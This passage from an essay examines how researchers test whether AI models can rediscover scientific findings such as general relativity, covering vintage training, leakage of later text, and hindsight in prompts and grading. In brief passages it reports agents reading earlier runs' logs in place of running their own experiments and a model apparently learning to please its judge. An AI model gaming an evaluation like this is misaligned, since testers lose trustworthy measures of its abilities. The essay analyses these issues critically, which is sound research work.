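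Asai and colleagues improved on this by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall, in one short sentence, relevant facts from before that date. On the indirect questions, this raised the success rate from 39% to 59% for Llama, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 70% for gpt-oss. Telling the models to think step by step lowered success rates on these questions, halving GPT-4o's to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. This is a problem for rediscovery tests, because developing a theory of gravity takes much more reasoning than fits in one short sentence.

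They also built a benchmark of 900 events from the thirteenth century onwards and asked Llama whether each had ever occurred, with pretend cutoffs set zero to nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked 72% of the time and the two-step recall method 90%. The correct answer was always "no", so a method that merely made the model more inclined to say no would also have scored well.

Newer models may follow the instruction better than these three, which date from 2024 and 2025, but the test would still not be a good one even if a model followed it perfectly. A model can avoid any mention of curved spacetime and still pick the line of reasoning that leads there, because what it learned about the theory still affects which ideas it rates as plausible. A failure would be just as hard to interpret. A model asked to answer like a physicist of 1911 may fail to come up with general relativity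 because it is following the instruction, since almost no physicist of 1911 would have come up with it either.

### Disguising the finding

AInstein, by Mishra and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and removes the vocabulary from the puzzles. How much this hides depends on whether the model recognises the problem in its new form. For example, testers might disguise natural selection by describing machines on a distant planet that build copies of themselves, with small errors, out of a metal that is running short, and asking how the machines will change over a thousand generations. A modern model would recognise natural selection at once. The name-blocking experiment suggests the same, since the Thinking version of Qwen still solved 93% of the shortest-route problems when it could not write Dijkstra's name. It described the method in other words and wrote the same program.

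Testers could disguise the original problem more heavily, but they would still have to decide which of its features to keep. In the example, they kept copying, errors and scarcity. Much of Darwin and Wallace's achievement was picking these out from a mass of facts about animals, plants and fossils. A tester who writes a puzzle that captures the discovery more closely therefore leaves less of that work for the model.

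One partial safeguard would be to ask the model afterwards which known finding the puzzle resembles, and to discard the puzzle if the model answers correctly. This would miss cases where the model draws on the original finding without being able to identify it.

### Using findings newer than the model

Researchers don't need to remove or disguise a finding published after a model's knowledge cutoff. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. The model is given the research question, proposes a subtopic and then a study, receives the paper's result, and chooses what to do next. If its proposal doesn't fit the paper, it gets increasingly explicit hints. At the end it lists its conclusions, and another model compares them with the paper's.

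All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. Cui takes this as a sign that their apparent skill comes partly from memory. That is plausible, but the later papers may have been harder, and 30 papers divided into two groups are too few to rule this out. The cutoffs are also uncertain, since many developers say little about their training data. A more convincing test would give the same papers to two models of similar ability, only one of which was trained late enough for its data to include them.

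Modern research systems also search the literature, so testers have to restrict what those searches can find. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a database of papers, limited searches to those from before 1 January 2026, and disabled internet access. They then had their system propose solutions to problems taken from machine-learning papers published after that date. Of 14,977 such papers, they randomly assigned 14,500 to training and 277 to the final test. Several groups often publish similar ideas within a few months of each other, so the system may have been trained on papers closely related to those in the test. A strict search cutoff does not prevent this indirect contamination. Dividing the papers by date, with the test papers last, would have been safer.

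Recent findings are also a poor historical baseline. It can take decades to learn which ones matter. Other groups working on the same finding may not have published yet, or may have given up when they saw the first paper. And each finding is useful as a target only briefly, because the next generation of models will have it in their training data.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

An unpublished finding should be safer still, and the best-known rediscovery claim of recent years is based on one. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of DNA in bacteria that can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. They make their own protein shells, but to enter a new bacterium they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Penadés's team wanted to know how the same cf-PICI could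 appear in different species of bacteria. After years of work, they found that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

Before publishing this, the team put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as the team's. The BBC reported in February 2025, in *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, that the hypothesis was unique to the team and that nobody had shared the findings. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

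*New Scientist* then reported that the system had been given a related paper the team published in 2023. That paper described how these elements take phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take them only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

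The question also contained clues. According to the preprint of Google's paper, the question was why cf-PICIs, but not other PICIs, are easily found in different species. This directs attention to the special ability of cf-PICIs to make their own shells. Together with a paper on stolen tails, the question gave the system a considerable head start. Yet Google's published account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), says that the system had "only minimal background information".

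Critics raised further objections in an online discussion started by the AI researcher Abram Demski. One was that the system had offered five hypotheses, which made a match more likely. The match was the first of the five, which weakens this objection. Another was that the researchers had chosen a problem they knew to have a satisfying answer. They did this deliberately. In Imperial College London's statement on the test, Penadés explained that they needed to set a question they had already explored themselves. Any rediscovery test has this feature, and it gives the system an advantage over scientists, who may spend years on a question with no good answer.

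The comparison between two days and several years is misleading for a different reason. The team spent much of those years doing experiments to test whether the idea was true. The system only had to propose it, and without the team's results nobody could have known that its first hypothesis was better than its second. Still, some of the other hypotheses were useful. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), Penadés and colleagues assess the top five and write that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

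As far as anyone has shown, the answer itself was properly hidden. The dispute is about how far it was from the 2023 paper. One reading is that the system avoided an assumption that had held back the leading experts. Another, suggested by *New Scientist*, is that it failed to take into account the limitation that had stopped them. Google and the team could have calibrated the test by giving the question and the 2023 paper to a dozen phage biologists from other laboratories. If half of them had suggested tails from different phages within an afternoon, that would have shown the answer was close to the paper. If none had, the system's success would be much more impressive.

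### Inventing a world

The last approach replaces real findings with invented ones. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe a benchmark they built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. It has five simulated worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and causal inference. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. A system called Albert uses copies of the same language model for different jobs, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and running them. It explores a world for up to 24 hours with three to six simulated instruments, then submits a theory. Other models count how many of the rules it found.

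The best models did well in some worlds and badly in others. GPT-5.5 found all the rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Gemini found all the rules in the causal world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics.

Two scoring choices make these results look better than they are. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model that finds all the rules in 30% of its runs would get full marks about 66% of the time, because 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. They also did not penalize false rules, so a theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three correct rules. They acknowledge this and would like to add a penalty.

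A model can't have memorised laws that someone has just made up, but it can still look for the answer elsewhere. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence for anyone working on the problem. But the runs were no longer independent, so the researchers isolated each one from the others. They also keep the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of future models' training data. In the web version of the report, ARIA (2026) also worries that worlds designed with the help of language models may happen to suit language models.

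Invented worlds come with no record of how many people found a given rule or how long it took them. Researchers could make a substitute by putting human scientists into the same worlds, each working alone, and counting how many find each rule. This would improve on the historical record in one respect, because the researchers would know for certain that the discoveries were independent. But it would measure a narrower skill, since Albert starts with a few instruments and a world known to have a handful of rules, while Einstein started with a large literature, much of it wrong, and had to decide which parts to give up.

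### How the methods compare

No method yet combines a capable model, a well-hidden target and a good historical record. Vintage training is the only one that provides the last two, and its main weakness, the limited capability of its models, is the one most likely to shrink as the models grow.

| Method | Capability of the model | How well it hides the target | Historical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
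| Vintage training | Low so far | Well, apart from later text that slips in | Yes |
| Unlearning | Mostly preserved, with some damage | Uncertain, as traces and related knowledge remain | Yes |
| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | Full, but long reasoning can break the pretence | Badly | Yes |
| Puzzle without the vocabulary | Full | Badly if the model recognises the problem | Yes, but the puzzle is easier than the original problem |
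| Recent or unpublished finding | Full | Well, if the cutoff is reliable and earlier papers don't give it away | Little so far |
| Invented world | Full | Well, if rules and logs stay secret | None, though researchers could test people |

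## Later text that slips into the training data

Talkie's training text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930. When Levine and colleagues asked the model who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, gave his term as 1933 to 1937 and listed three New Deal laws. The model can also produce some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. The announcement that reports these results also describes vintage models as "contamination-free by construction".

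Talkie's answer wrongly dates the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, though Congress passed it in March 1933, and puts the end of Roosevelt's presidency eight years too early. So its training data probably contains little about the 1930s. But any document that describes the division of Germany was written after Sikorsky's helicopter patent, Turing's paper and Carlson's photocopying patent, the targets Levine and colleagues suggested. If talkie produced one of these inventions, they would have to show that the later documents in its training data did not describe it.

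### How it gets in

Many leaks come from misdated texts. TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a likely source, a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue may date every volume of such a series to the year the series began, here 1882, so the filter let later volumes through. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

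Dating a series by its first volume is an especially bad error in a test about science, because scientists publish in journals that run for many years. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, and in 1920 it published the eclipse measurements that supported Einstein's prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. A filter that used the 1665 date would let that paper into a corpus meant to end in 1913.

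Some collections have no dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. The first version dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The corpus turned out to be mostly text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu prompted the resulting model with "fire-wheel carriage", an old term for a train, it continued with "what is now called a train".

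Even a correct date may apply to only part of a book. Hla's physics collection includes a text by Ludwig Boltzmann with a translator's foreword that names Einstein, who published his first paper in 1901. One medical classic in Liu's corpus still has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. In a translation, all the wording is later than the original. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and found that it included 11 volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s. They were included because the library that supplied them classifies translations by the period of the original work.

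Translations are a difficult problem for a test on relativity because much of the physics behind it appeared in German. Boltzmann's lectures on gas theory, for example, were published in German in the 1890s but not in English until 1964. Excluding late translations leaves out this physics, but including them adds a modern translator's vocabulary and notes to the training data.

When AI transcribes an old page, it sometimes inserts modern facts. Checking the book's date would not catch these errors, so someone would have to compare the transcript with the scanned page.

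Builders sometimes know that their training data includes later text. In the Hugging Face model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that his standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", but he does not specify what or how much. For the model on that card, he started again from a base trained only on earlier text. But Luo and colleagues tested the standard model, under the name GPT-1900. The physics models built on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* also appear to derive from the standard model, although the card for that model lists its base as 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text.

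### Filters and what they cost

Catalogue dates are the easiest filter to apply, and builders usually start with them. They are least reliable for material of uncertain origin. Kocur took most of his corpus from the Internet Archive, an open online library, and checked the nearly 4,000 documents there that did not come from Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from a lending collection that holds modern books still in copyright, and the date filter had caught none of them.

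Keyword searches catch some of the later text that the dates miss. Kocur searched for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for copyright notices and for book numbers, but he had to read many of the hits in context. "Stalin" was also a surname in the press of 1914, and the name of the later communist state, the Polish People's Republic, was already a slogan in 1905. Dates can be just as misleading. One newspaper of 1908 described a loan to be repaid by 1968, and the scanning software had misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989.

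Kocur therefore excluded any document containing one of the clearest markers, but counted ambiguous words and late dates against a document only if its spelling also looked modern. This filtering and the removal of duplicates took out 3,733 documents, or 2.5% of the text. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

Hla's filter has three levels, according to the Hugging Face card for his corpus. It rejects any document that contains an unmistakably later term, such as "photon" or "transistor". It also rejects documents that mention five or more post-1900 years or contain at least three ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation".

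All three words were in use before 1900. "Quantum" was a scholarly word for an amount, "nuclear" described the nuclei of cells and comets, and "radiation" was the usual term for how hot bodies give off heat. An encyclopedia volume from the 1880s could easily contain all of them. The filter is also more likely to remove physics books than novels. Hla's first target, energy quanta, came out of the study of radiation, so a stricter filter leaves the model less to learn from about the problem it is supposed to solve.

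Filters for bad scans can also remove good pages of physics. For TypewriterLM, Hla scores documents by how common their tokens are, which penalises specialised texts as well as garbled ones. Kocur dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. Those lines contained 52% of all the digits in the collection, so it lost much of the material in its tables and price lists. In a physics corpus, the losses would include measurements. The lines also contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, some of which could have helped Kocur identify later documents.

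Levine and colleagues' anachronism classifier scores whole documents, so a two-page modern foreword in a 400-page book may go undetected or lead the builders to discard the whole book. In Liu's second attempt, a modern language model classified most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and a program then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, modern publishers or modern scholars. These deletions removed only 0.16% of the text. But Liu also left out 825 books that the model could not date, which biases the corpus against poorly documented kinds of writing.

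Builders need to check a filter with evidence that the filter didn't use. Liu points out that the absence of the filter's own keywords shows only that the filter ran. Liu searched the cleaned corpus for other signs of later text and found prefaces dated between 1841 and 1850, Japanese editors' notes from as late as 1928, and at least four whole books that appear to have been written after 1840. Kocur checked the library's records after training and found 90 documents that were certainly too late, or 0.04% of the text. Counting every doubtful translation and late work would raise this to 0.38%.

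Even these small percentages can amount to a lot of text, because the corpora are large. If 0.04% of talkie's training text were from after the cutoff, that would be about 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books. Nobody outside the project can check for such text, because the team hasn't released its list of sources. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) criticise this in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, though their main concern is whose voices the old texts leave out. Luo and colleagues could trace the leak about Czechoslovakia because they had a corpus they could search.

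### Asking about later events

Researchers who can't see the training text can still check for later text by questioning the model. HISTORY-EVENT, the history quiz that Luo and colleagues gave to vintage models, also covers events after the models' cutoffs.

1. They started with their 2,344 events from Wikipedia, which run from 1700 to 2025, and removed 196 whose descriptions contained a year.
2. They put the remaining questions to a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept the 1,744 events that it dated correctly and clearly knew about.
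3. They gave each vintage model the description of an event and asked it to explain what the event was and when it happened.
4. Gemini scored the answers. A strict pass required the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. A lenient pass required only the extra information.

A pass counts as knowledge if the event came before the model's cutoff and as leakage if it came after. The table gives results for the version of each model trained to answer questions, except for TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model of London English from 1800 to 1875 that only continues text.

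| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero in the last column is little evidence that it is the cleanest model. It could not correctly explain and date a single event from its own period, so it would probably have scored zero on later events even if its builders had added some twentieth-century history to its training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a model's failure to recall later events is informative only if the model can recall earlier ones.

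TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one pass among 1,168 later events. The model passes on only 6.2% of earlier events, though its books presumably cover most of them. If the leaked text covered later events as well as the books cover earlier ones, one pass would suggest roughly 16 leaked events (1 / 0.062 ≈ 16). The real number could be much higher, since a leaked event may appear in a single footnote, while the French Revolution appears in thousands of books. One pass is also too little data for a firm estimate.

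Talkie's strict leakage score is zero, even though it can produce the names of Roosevelt's laws. In an earlier run, Luo and colleagues had recorded an output that dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Whether weakly memorized text shows up in an answer depends on the wording of the question and on chance. The test also misses modern books about old subjects. If a model learned about Isaac Newton from a 1980 biography, its answers would count as legitimate knowledge, although the biography might explain at length what Einstein later changed.

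### Measuring surprise across the cutoff

Surprisal does not require the model to answer anything, so it suits weak models better. To reduce the effect of new words such as "NASA", Liu replaced short event descriptions with long chronicles in a fairly uniform style.

The main test text is the annals in the *Qingshi gao*, a draft history of the Qing dynasty compiled from 1914 to 1927. The annals narrate events year by year from 1645 to 1911, starting well before the 1840 cutoff and ending well after it. They are not in the training corpus, but many of the older court records that the compilers used are. A model trained on those records should predict the early years better than the later ones.

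Some years may be harder for any model, for instance because they are full of unusual names. Liu therefore divides the model's surprisal by that of a modern reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same paragraphs:

relative surprisal = bits per character for the tested model / bits per character for the reference model

The result of the test is then a ratio of two of these values:

post/pre ratio = relative surprisal for events after 1840 / relative surprisal for events up to 1820

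Lüshi-1840, a model with 983 million parameters, had a relative surprisal of 0.958 on the earlier events, so it predicted them slightly better than the much larger Qwen model did. Its relative surprisal rose to 1.326 on the later events, for a post/pre ratio of about 1.38 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). The ratio was 1.40 within the chapters on 1736 to 1874, which a single compiler drafted, so a change of author does not explain the rise.

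A ratio near 1 would mean that the cutoff makes no difference. Four modern general-purpose models scored between 0.99 and 1.01, but other models trained on old text also scored above 1, whether or not their text stopped in 1840.

| Model | Training text | Post/pre ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | Books selected as written before 1840 | 1.38 |
| Smaller model | The same books | 1.33 |
| Smaller model, extended | The same books plus later court records and other later books | 1.16 |
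| Smaller model, early | Only books not labelled as Qing, so mostly before 1644 | 1.09 |
| Liu's failed first version | Mostly before 1644, with later material mixed in | 1.09 |
| An older GPT-2 model | A collection that includes the test text itself | 1.09 |

The GPT-2 model was trained on the annals and still did relatively worse on the later years. A rise in difficulty therefore does not prove that a model has a cutoff, and Liu warns that the shape of the curve cannot be used to date one.

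The comparison between the second and third rows is better evidence. These two models have the same design, but the extended one was trained on 2.7% more text, all of it late. They predicted text from each decade up to the 1810s almost equally well, but their results diverged from the 1820s, when the added court records begin. So the measure responds to later sources in the decades they cover.

Lüshi-1840's corpus also ends earlier than its label suggests. The model's relative surprisal was already rising in the 1820s because the court chronicles in the corpus stop in 1820, and the chronicle of the next reign was not compiled until 1856. The model therefore has little information about court affairs in the last 20 years before its cutoff. In a rediscovery test, a gap like this could remove the findings on which the target was built.

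The method is far too insensitive to show that a corpus contains no later text. Adding 2.7% of later text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, but the four late books Liu found make up only 0.05% of the corpus. Liu concludes that none of the tests of the model's knowledge would have detected the later text known to remain.

### Searching for the target itself

Even if the training data fully reveals one later event, a model's average surprisal over many events may barely change. Suppose a model averages 1.6 bits per byte on 1,000 later events, and a leaked book then halves its surprisal on one of them from 1.6 to 0.8. The average falls to 1.5992, which no one would notice. If the target is not among the 1,000 events, the average may not change at all.

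Leaked text does not have to contain unfamiliar words. Kocur tested his largest model on 14 later words that his filter had never used, including the Polish for "penicillin", "radar" and "laser". Its loss was about 4.0 bits per byte on these words, against 0.9 on terms from the period, which is good evidence that it was trained on little later text. But its loss on the Polish for "Second World War" was only 0.73, because each word in the phrase was ordinary in 1900. A sentence stating that gravity is the curvature of space and time would be similarly hard to detect, and it would reveal the central idea of general relativity.

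A model might not learn much from one such sentence, since thirty tokens are one part in 1.8 billion of TypewriterLM's corpus. The danger is greater in a small specialised collection added at the end of training, such as Hla's physics texts, where a sentence makes up about 76 times as large a share of the text as in his main corpus. He also trained the pre-1900 version on the physics collection five times, so a foreword there deserves more attention than one in a random novel.

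Only one of Liu's tests exposed the contamination. Its prompt listed the names of the Qing emperors' reigns in order, ending with the one current in 1840. The failed first version of the model ranked the first character of the next reign's name, which came into use in 1851, as the most likely continuation. After Liu rebuilt the corpus, the new model ranked it 203rd.

For general relativity, testers could begin with the training text and search for:

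- Einstein's name in any document that the catalogue dates to before 1905;
- later terms, including "general relativity", and their equivalents in other languages;
- the figure of 1.7 or 1.75 seconds of arc for the bending of starlight by the Sun, which Einstein reached only in 1915 (his figure of 1911 was about half as large);
- mentions of the eclipse of 1919;
- passages that connect gravity with the curvature of space, in whatever words.

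Someone who knows the history would have to read the search hits. In 1870 the mathematician William Clifford suggested that matter and its motion might be only changes in the curvature of space. An automatic filter might mistake his paper for later text and remove it, though the model should be trained on texts like this. Scanning often garbles equations, so it is better to search for the sentences around them.

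Before giving the model the problem, the testers could compare its surprisal on versions of a sentence that differ only in the angle by which the Sun bends starlight. Clearly lower surprisal for 1.7 seconds of arc than for other values would be suspicious, because the model would not yet have derived anything. The testers could also ask about Einstein's later career in several ways, since one wording may miss knowledge that another reveals.

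If the model passes, testers can also check its reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper on testing forecasts with past events, proposes splitting a model's explanation into single claims, finding out when each became known, and measuring how much each influenced the prediction. This is more useful than counting leaks, because a leaked fact about the United Nations matters far less to a theory of gravity than one about Mercury's orbit. The method is harder to apply to discoveries, because a new idea has no source from before the cutoff, whether the model thought of it or read it in a later book. It can show that the steps leading to the idea were available at the time, but not where the idea itself came from.

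Builders could also measure the smallest leak their checks can detect. They could invent a physical effect, describe it in one document of a training corpus, ten documents of a second copy and a hundred of a third, and train a small model on each copy. If the checks detected the effect only in the model whose corpus had a hundred documents describing it, a clean result for general relativity would not rule out that the training data contained ten forewords like the one in Hla's Boltzmann.

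## Hindsight in the questions, the training and the grading

Some later knowledge would remain in a rediscovery test even if every later document were removed from the training text, and a search of the corpus would not find it. The people who write the questions know the answer, and the modern models that help with post-training and grading were trained on text that contains it. Librarians and testers also know which old ideas turned out to matter, and this affects which texts the model learns from and which problems it has to solve.

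### What the question gives away

The problem is older than language models. From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues built BACON, a series of programs that look for laws in tables of numbers. One of BACON's first successes was rediscovering Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). BACON follows simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it calculates their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a result is the same in every row, it reports a law.

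| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

The three planets in BACON's data are invented. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer compares the data with the historical sources and quotes the builders' admission that these numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". A later version used realistic distances, but its second column was a measure of angular motion that Heeffer could not find in any table in Kepler's book.

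For the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water, the builders gave BACON the sines of the angles. Realising that sines were the thing to compare was much of the discovery. The main table of measurements until then was Ptolemy's, from the second century, and Heeffer shows that it fits a different formula exactly:

angle in water = (33n − n²) / 4 degrees, where n is the angle in air in tens of degrees

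For 30 degrees this gives 22.5 degrees, as in Ptolemy's table. A program looking for the best fit to the historical data would therefore have found the wrong law. Kepler, who used a medieval version of the table, suspected that its compiler had adjusted the measurements to make them regular. That suspicion is unnecessary when someone who knows the law has prepared the data.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that BACON's success depended on hindsight. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, while the program started with the relevant quantities already picked out. They also rejected the defence that a separate "representation module" could prepare the data, because they did not think perceiving a situation could be separated from thinking about it.

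*Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) applies the objection to STAHLp, a related program that rediscovered the role of oxygen. The program started from just two statements about mercury and its oxide. One treated a gas as an ingredient of a compound, though chemists in continental Europe did not yet think that air could combine chemically with other substances. Getting them to accept this was a large part of Lavoisier's achievement.

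The builders had several replies. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon treated finding laws in data as one of a scientist's many tasks, alongside formulating problems and inventing ways to represent them, and argued that all of these use the same kind of search. He also thought that an explanation of any discovery has to take earlier work as given. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reported that the program could identify and ignore irrelevant variables. This is a partial answer, since it applies only to variables that somebody has put in the table. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Simon still maintained that BACON had started from the same initial conditions as the discoverers, but Heeffer's comparison contradicts this for at least two of the laws.

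Simon's other evidence was an experiment, reported in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1989), in which 14 college students looked for a function to fit Kepler's data without being told what the numbers were. Four found the third law, and a fifth came very close. Simon took this as a sign that discovery is ordinary problem solving. The result also suggests that much of the difficulty was in preparing the data. Kepler had worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the law, while more than a quarter of the students found it once somebody had put the right two columns side by side.

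*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) tested the value of a hint more directly. The tests used a then-unpublished formula for how water waves scatter off one another. The agents had a program that calculated the exact answer for any allowed set of wave frequencies, and they had to find the general formula. This is difficult because a different polynomial applies in each region of frequencies, and the formula has to cover all of them.

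Zhou and colleagues gave six AI agents the problem in three versions. In one, they correctly told the agents that the polynomial changes from region to region, but not where or how. In another, they wrongly suggested that a single ratio of polynomials would work everywhere. In the third, they suggested no type of formula.

| Prompt | Complete formula | Correct in part | No correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
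| True hint | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| False hint | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No hint | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All four successes came from the six runs with the true hint, which would happen only about once in 200 times if the prompts made no difference. But the prompts also gave different advice on testing, so the hint may not be the only cause. Two teams of three agents later found the formula without a hint, using more computation.

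Hla gives a similar hint by stating in the questions that one of the classical assumptions must fail. Benrimoh and colleagues warn testers against this kind of "guiding hand", which includes drawing attention to facts that only later proved crucial. Such hints are hard to remove. For AInstein, Mishra and colleagues had a language model turn each paper's abstract into a problem statement without the solution. But that model had read the solution, so its problem statements may still hint at it.

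A safer way is to take the question from someone who did not know the answer. In 1900, Lord Kelvin gave a lecture on two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and the other was a problem with how energy divides among the motions of molecules. Testers could give a model Kelvin's own words, but they would still be choosing his lecture from among many because those two clouds led to relativity and quantum theory. Like Zhou and colleagues, they could also run each target with several amounts of help to show how much the result depends on that help.

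### Training by models that know the answer

After talkie had learned from etiquette manuals and cookbooks how to answer questions, Levine and colleagues used two modern models to improve it. They wrote prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well talkie's answers followed the instructions. They then trained talkie to produce answers more like the higher-rated ones. The average rating of its answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last stage, they trained talkie on a selection of its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

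Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. The present version's style seems less affected. On *Chronologic*, its average error in matching a requested date was 13 years after the training, down from 30, and its score for authenticity barely changed. But a model can keep its period style while learning which ideas a modern reader likes.

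A judge can teach a model an idea without stating it. Suppose that a model proposes that light comes in separate portions in 1 of every 100 answers about the photoelectric effect. The judge knows about photons and gives those answers higher marks, and each round of training doubles the odds of producing one. After seven rounds the odds have risen from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99, so more than half of the answers mention portions. Nobody has shown the model any text from after 1900, but the judge's marks have indicated which of its guesses was right. If the marks depend mostly on the phrase, the model may learn the phrase without learning any reason for it.

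Hla's training is more exposed to this than talkie's, because he rewarded his model for its answers to physics questions. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. Even if the rewarded questions were completely different from the test questions, the model could learn that the right response to a puzzling observation is to give up classical physics.

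Physicists of the period had no such assurance. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus without changing Newton's law of gravity, by proposing an unseen planet that turned out to be Neptune. Many expected the drift in Mercury's orbit to have a similar explanation, but this time the law was wrong. A model rewarded only for rejecting the old physics would do well on Mercury and badly on Uranus. Testers could include both kinds of case in the training, but they would still have to choose the proportions, which a physicist in 1900 did not know either.

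The question-and-answer pairs used before the rewards can also introduce hindsight. An answer copied word for word from an 1890 book contains no later knowledge, but whoever selects the passages may prefer those that resemble modern physics. Luo and colleagues require answers to use only the words of a period passage, which keeps out later vocabulary but doesn't prevent this selection bias.

Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges. Such a judge could not reward an idea for being modern, but it might be unable to tell whether an answer is right. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a similar problem in an experiment with modern models. The judge saw a question about a story, two possible answers and an argument, but not the story itself, so it could not meaningfully reward correctness and probably rewarded plausibility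 instead.

Another option is to reward predictions that match measurements from the period. This would work for the radiation from hot bodies, whose spectrum physicists in Berlin had measured by 1900. It would favour Planck's formula, though not necessarily the idea of energy quanta that he used to derive it. There was much less data to match for the photoelectric effect. Robert Millikan did not publish precise measurements of how the electrons' energy depends on the light's frequency until 1916, after years of testing Einstein's equation.

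Whatever the method, testers can compare the model before and after post-training on conversation. If this training lowers the model's surprisal on a statement of the target much more than on similar false statements, the judge has probably passed on information about the target. A small shift towards a modern way of approaching problems would be harder to detect.

### Graders who know the answer

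The same knowledge can distort the marks. A grader who is looking for photons may find them in an answer about pulses of light, even if the model was only repeating Stokes's theory of X-rays. A model trained on old books might also write that light consists of particles because Newton thought so. Hla suspects that his model learned to give answers the judge would score highly, so its score may have risen partly because its answers came to resemble what the judge was looking for.

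One experiment suggests that a model's judgement of scientific ideas can depend heavily on knowing the historical outcome. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model with 20 billion parameters saw pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's ether theory, and had to say which was the reinterpretation. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them.

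The result varied a lot between pairs. On Einstein and Lorentz, the model was right every time even without the names, either because it recognised the episode or because the difference was clear. On the discovery of quasicrystals, which are crystals whose pattern never exactly repeats, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% without the names. A grader that can pick the right answer only when it sees the names is not assessing the reasoning. However, there were only five pairs, two of them made up, and the researchers repeated each twelve times, so the overall percentages are less precise than 60 trials suggest.

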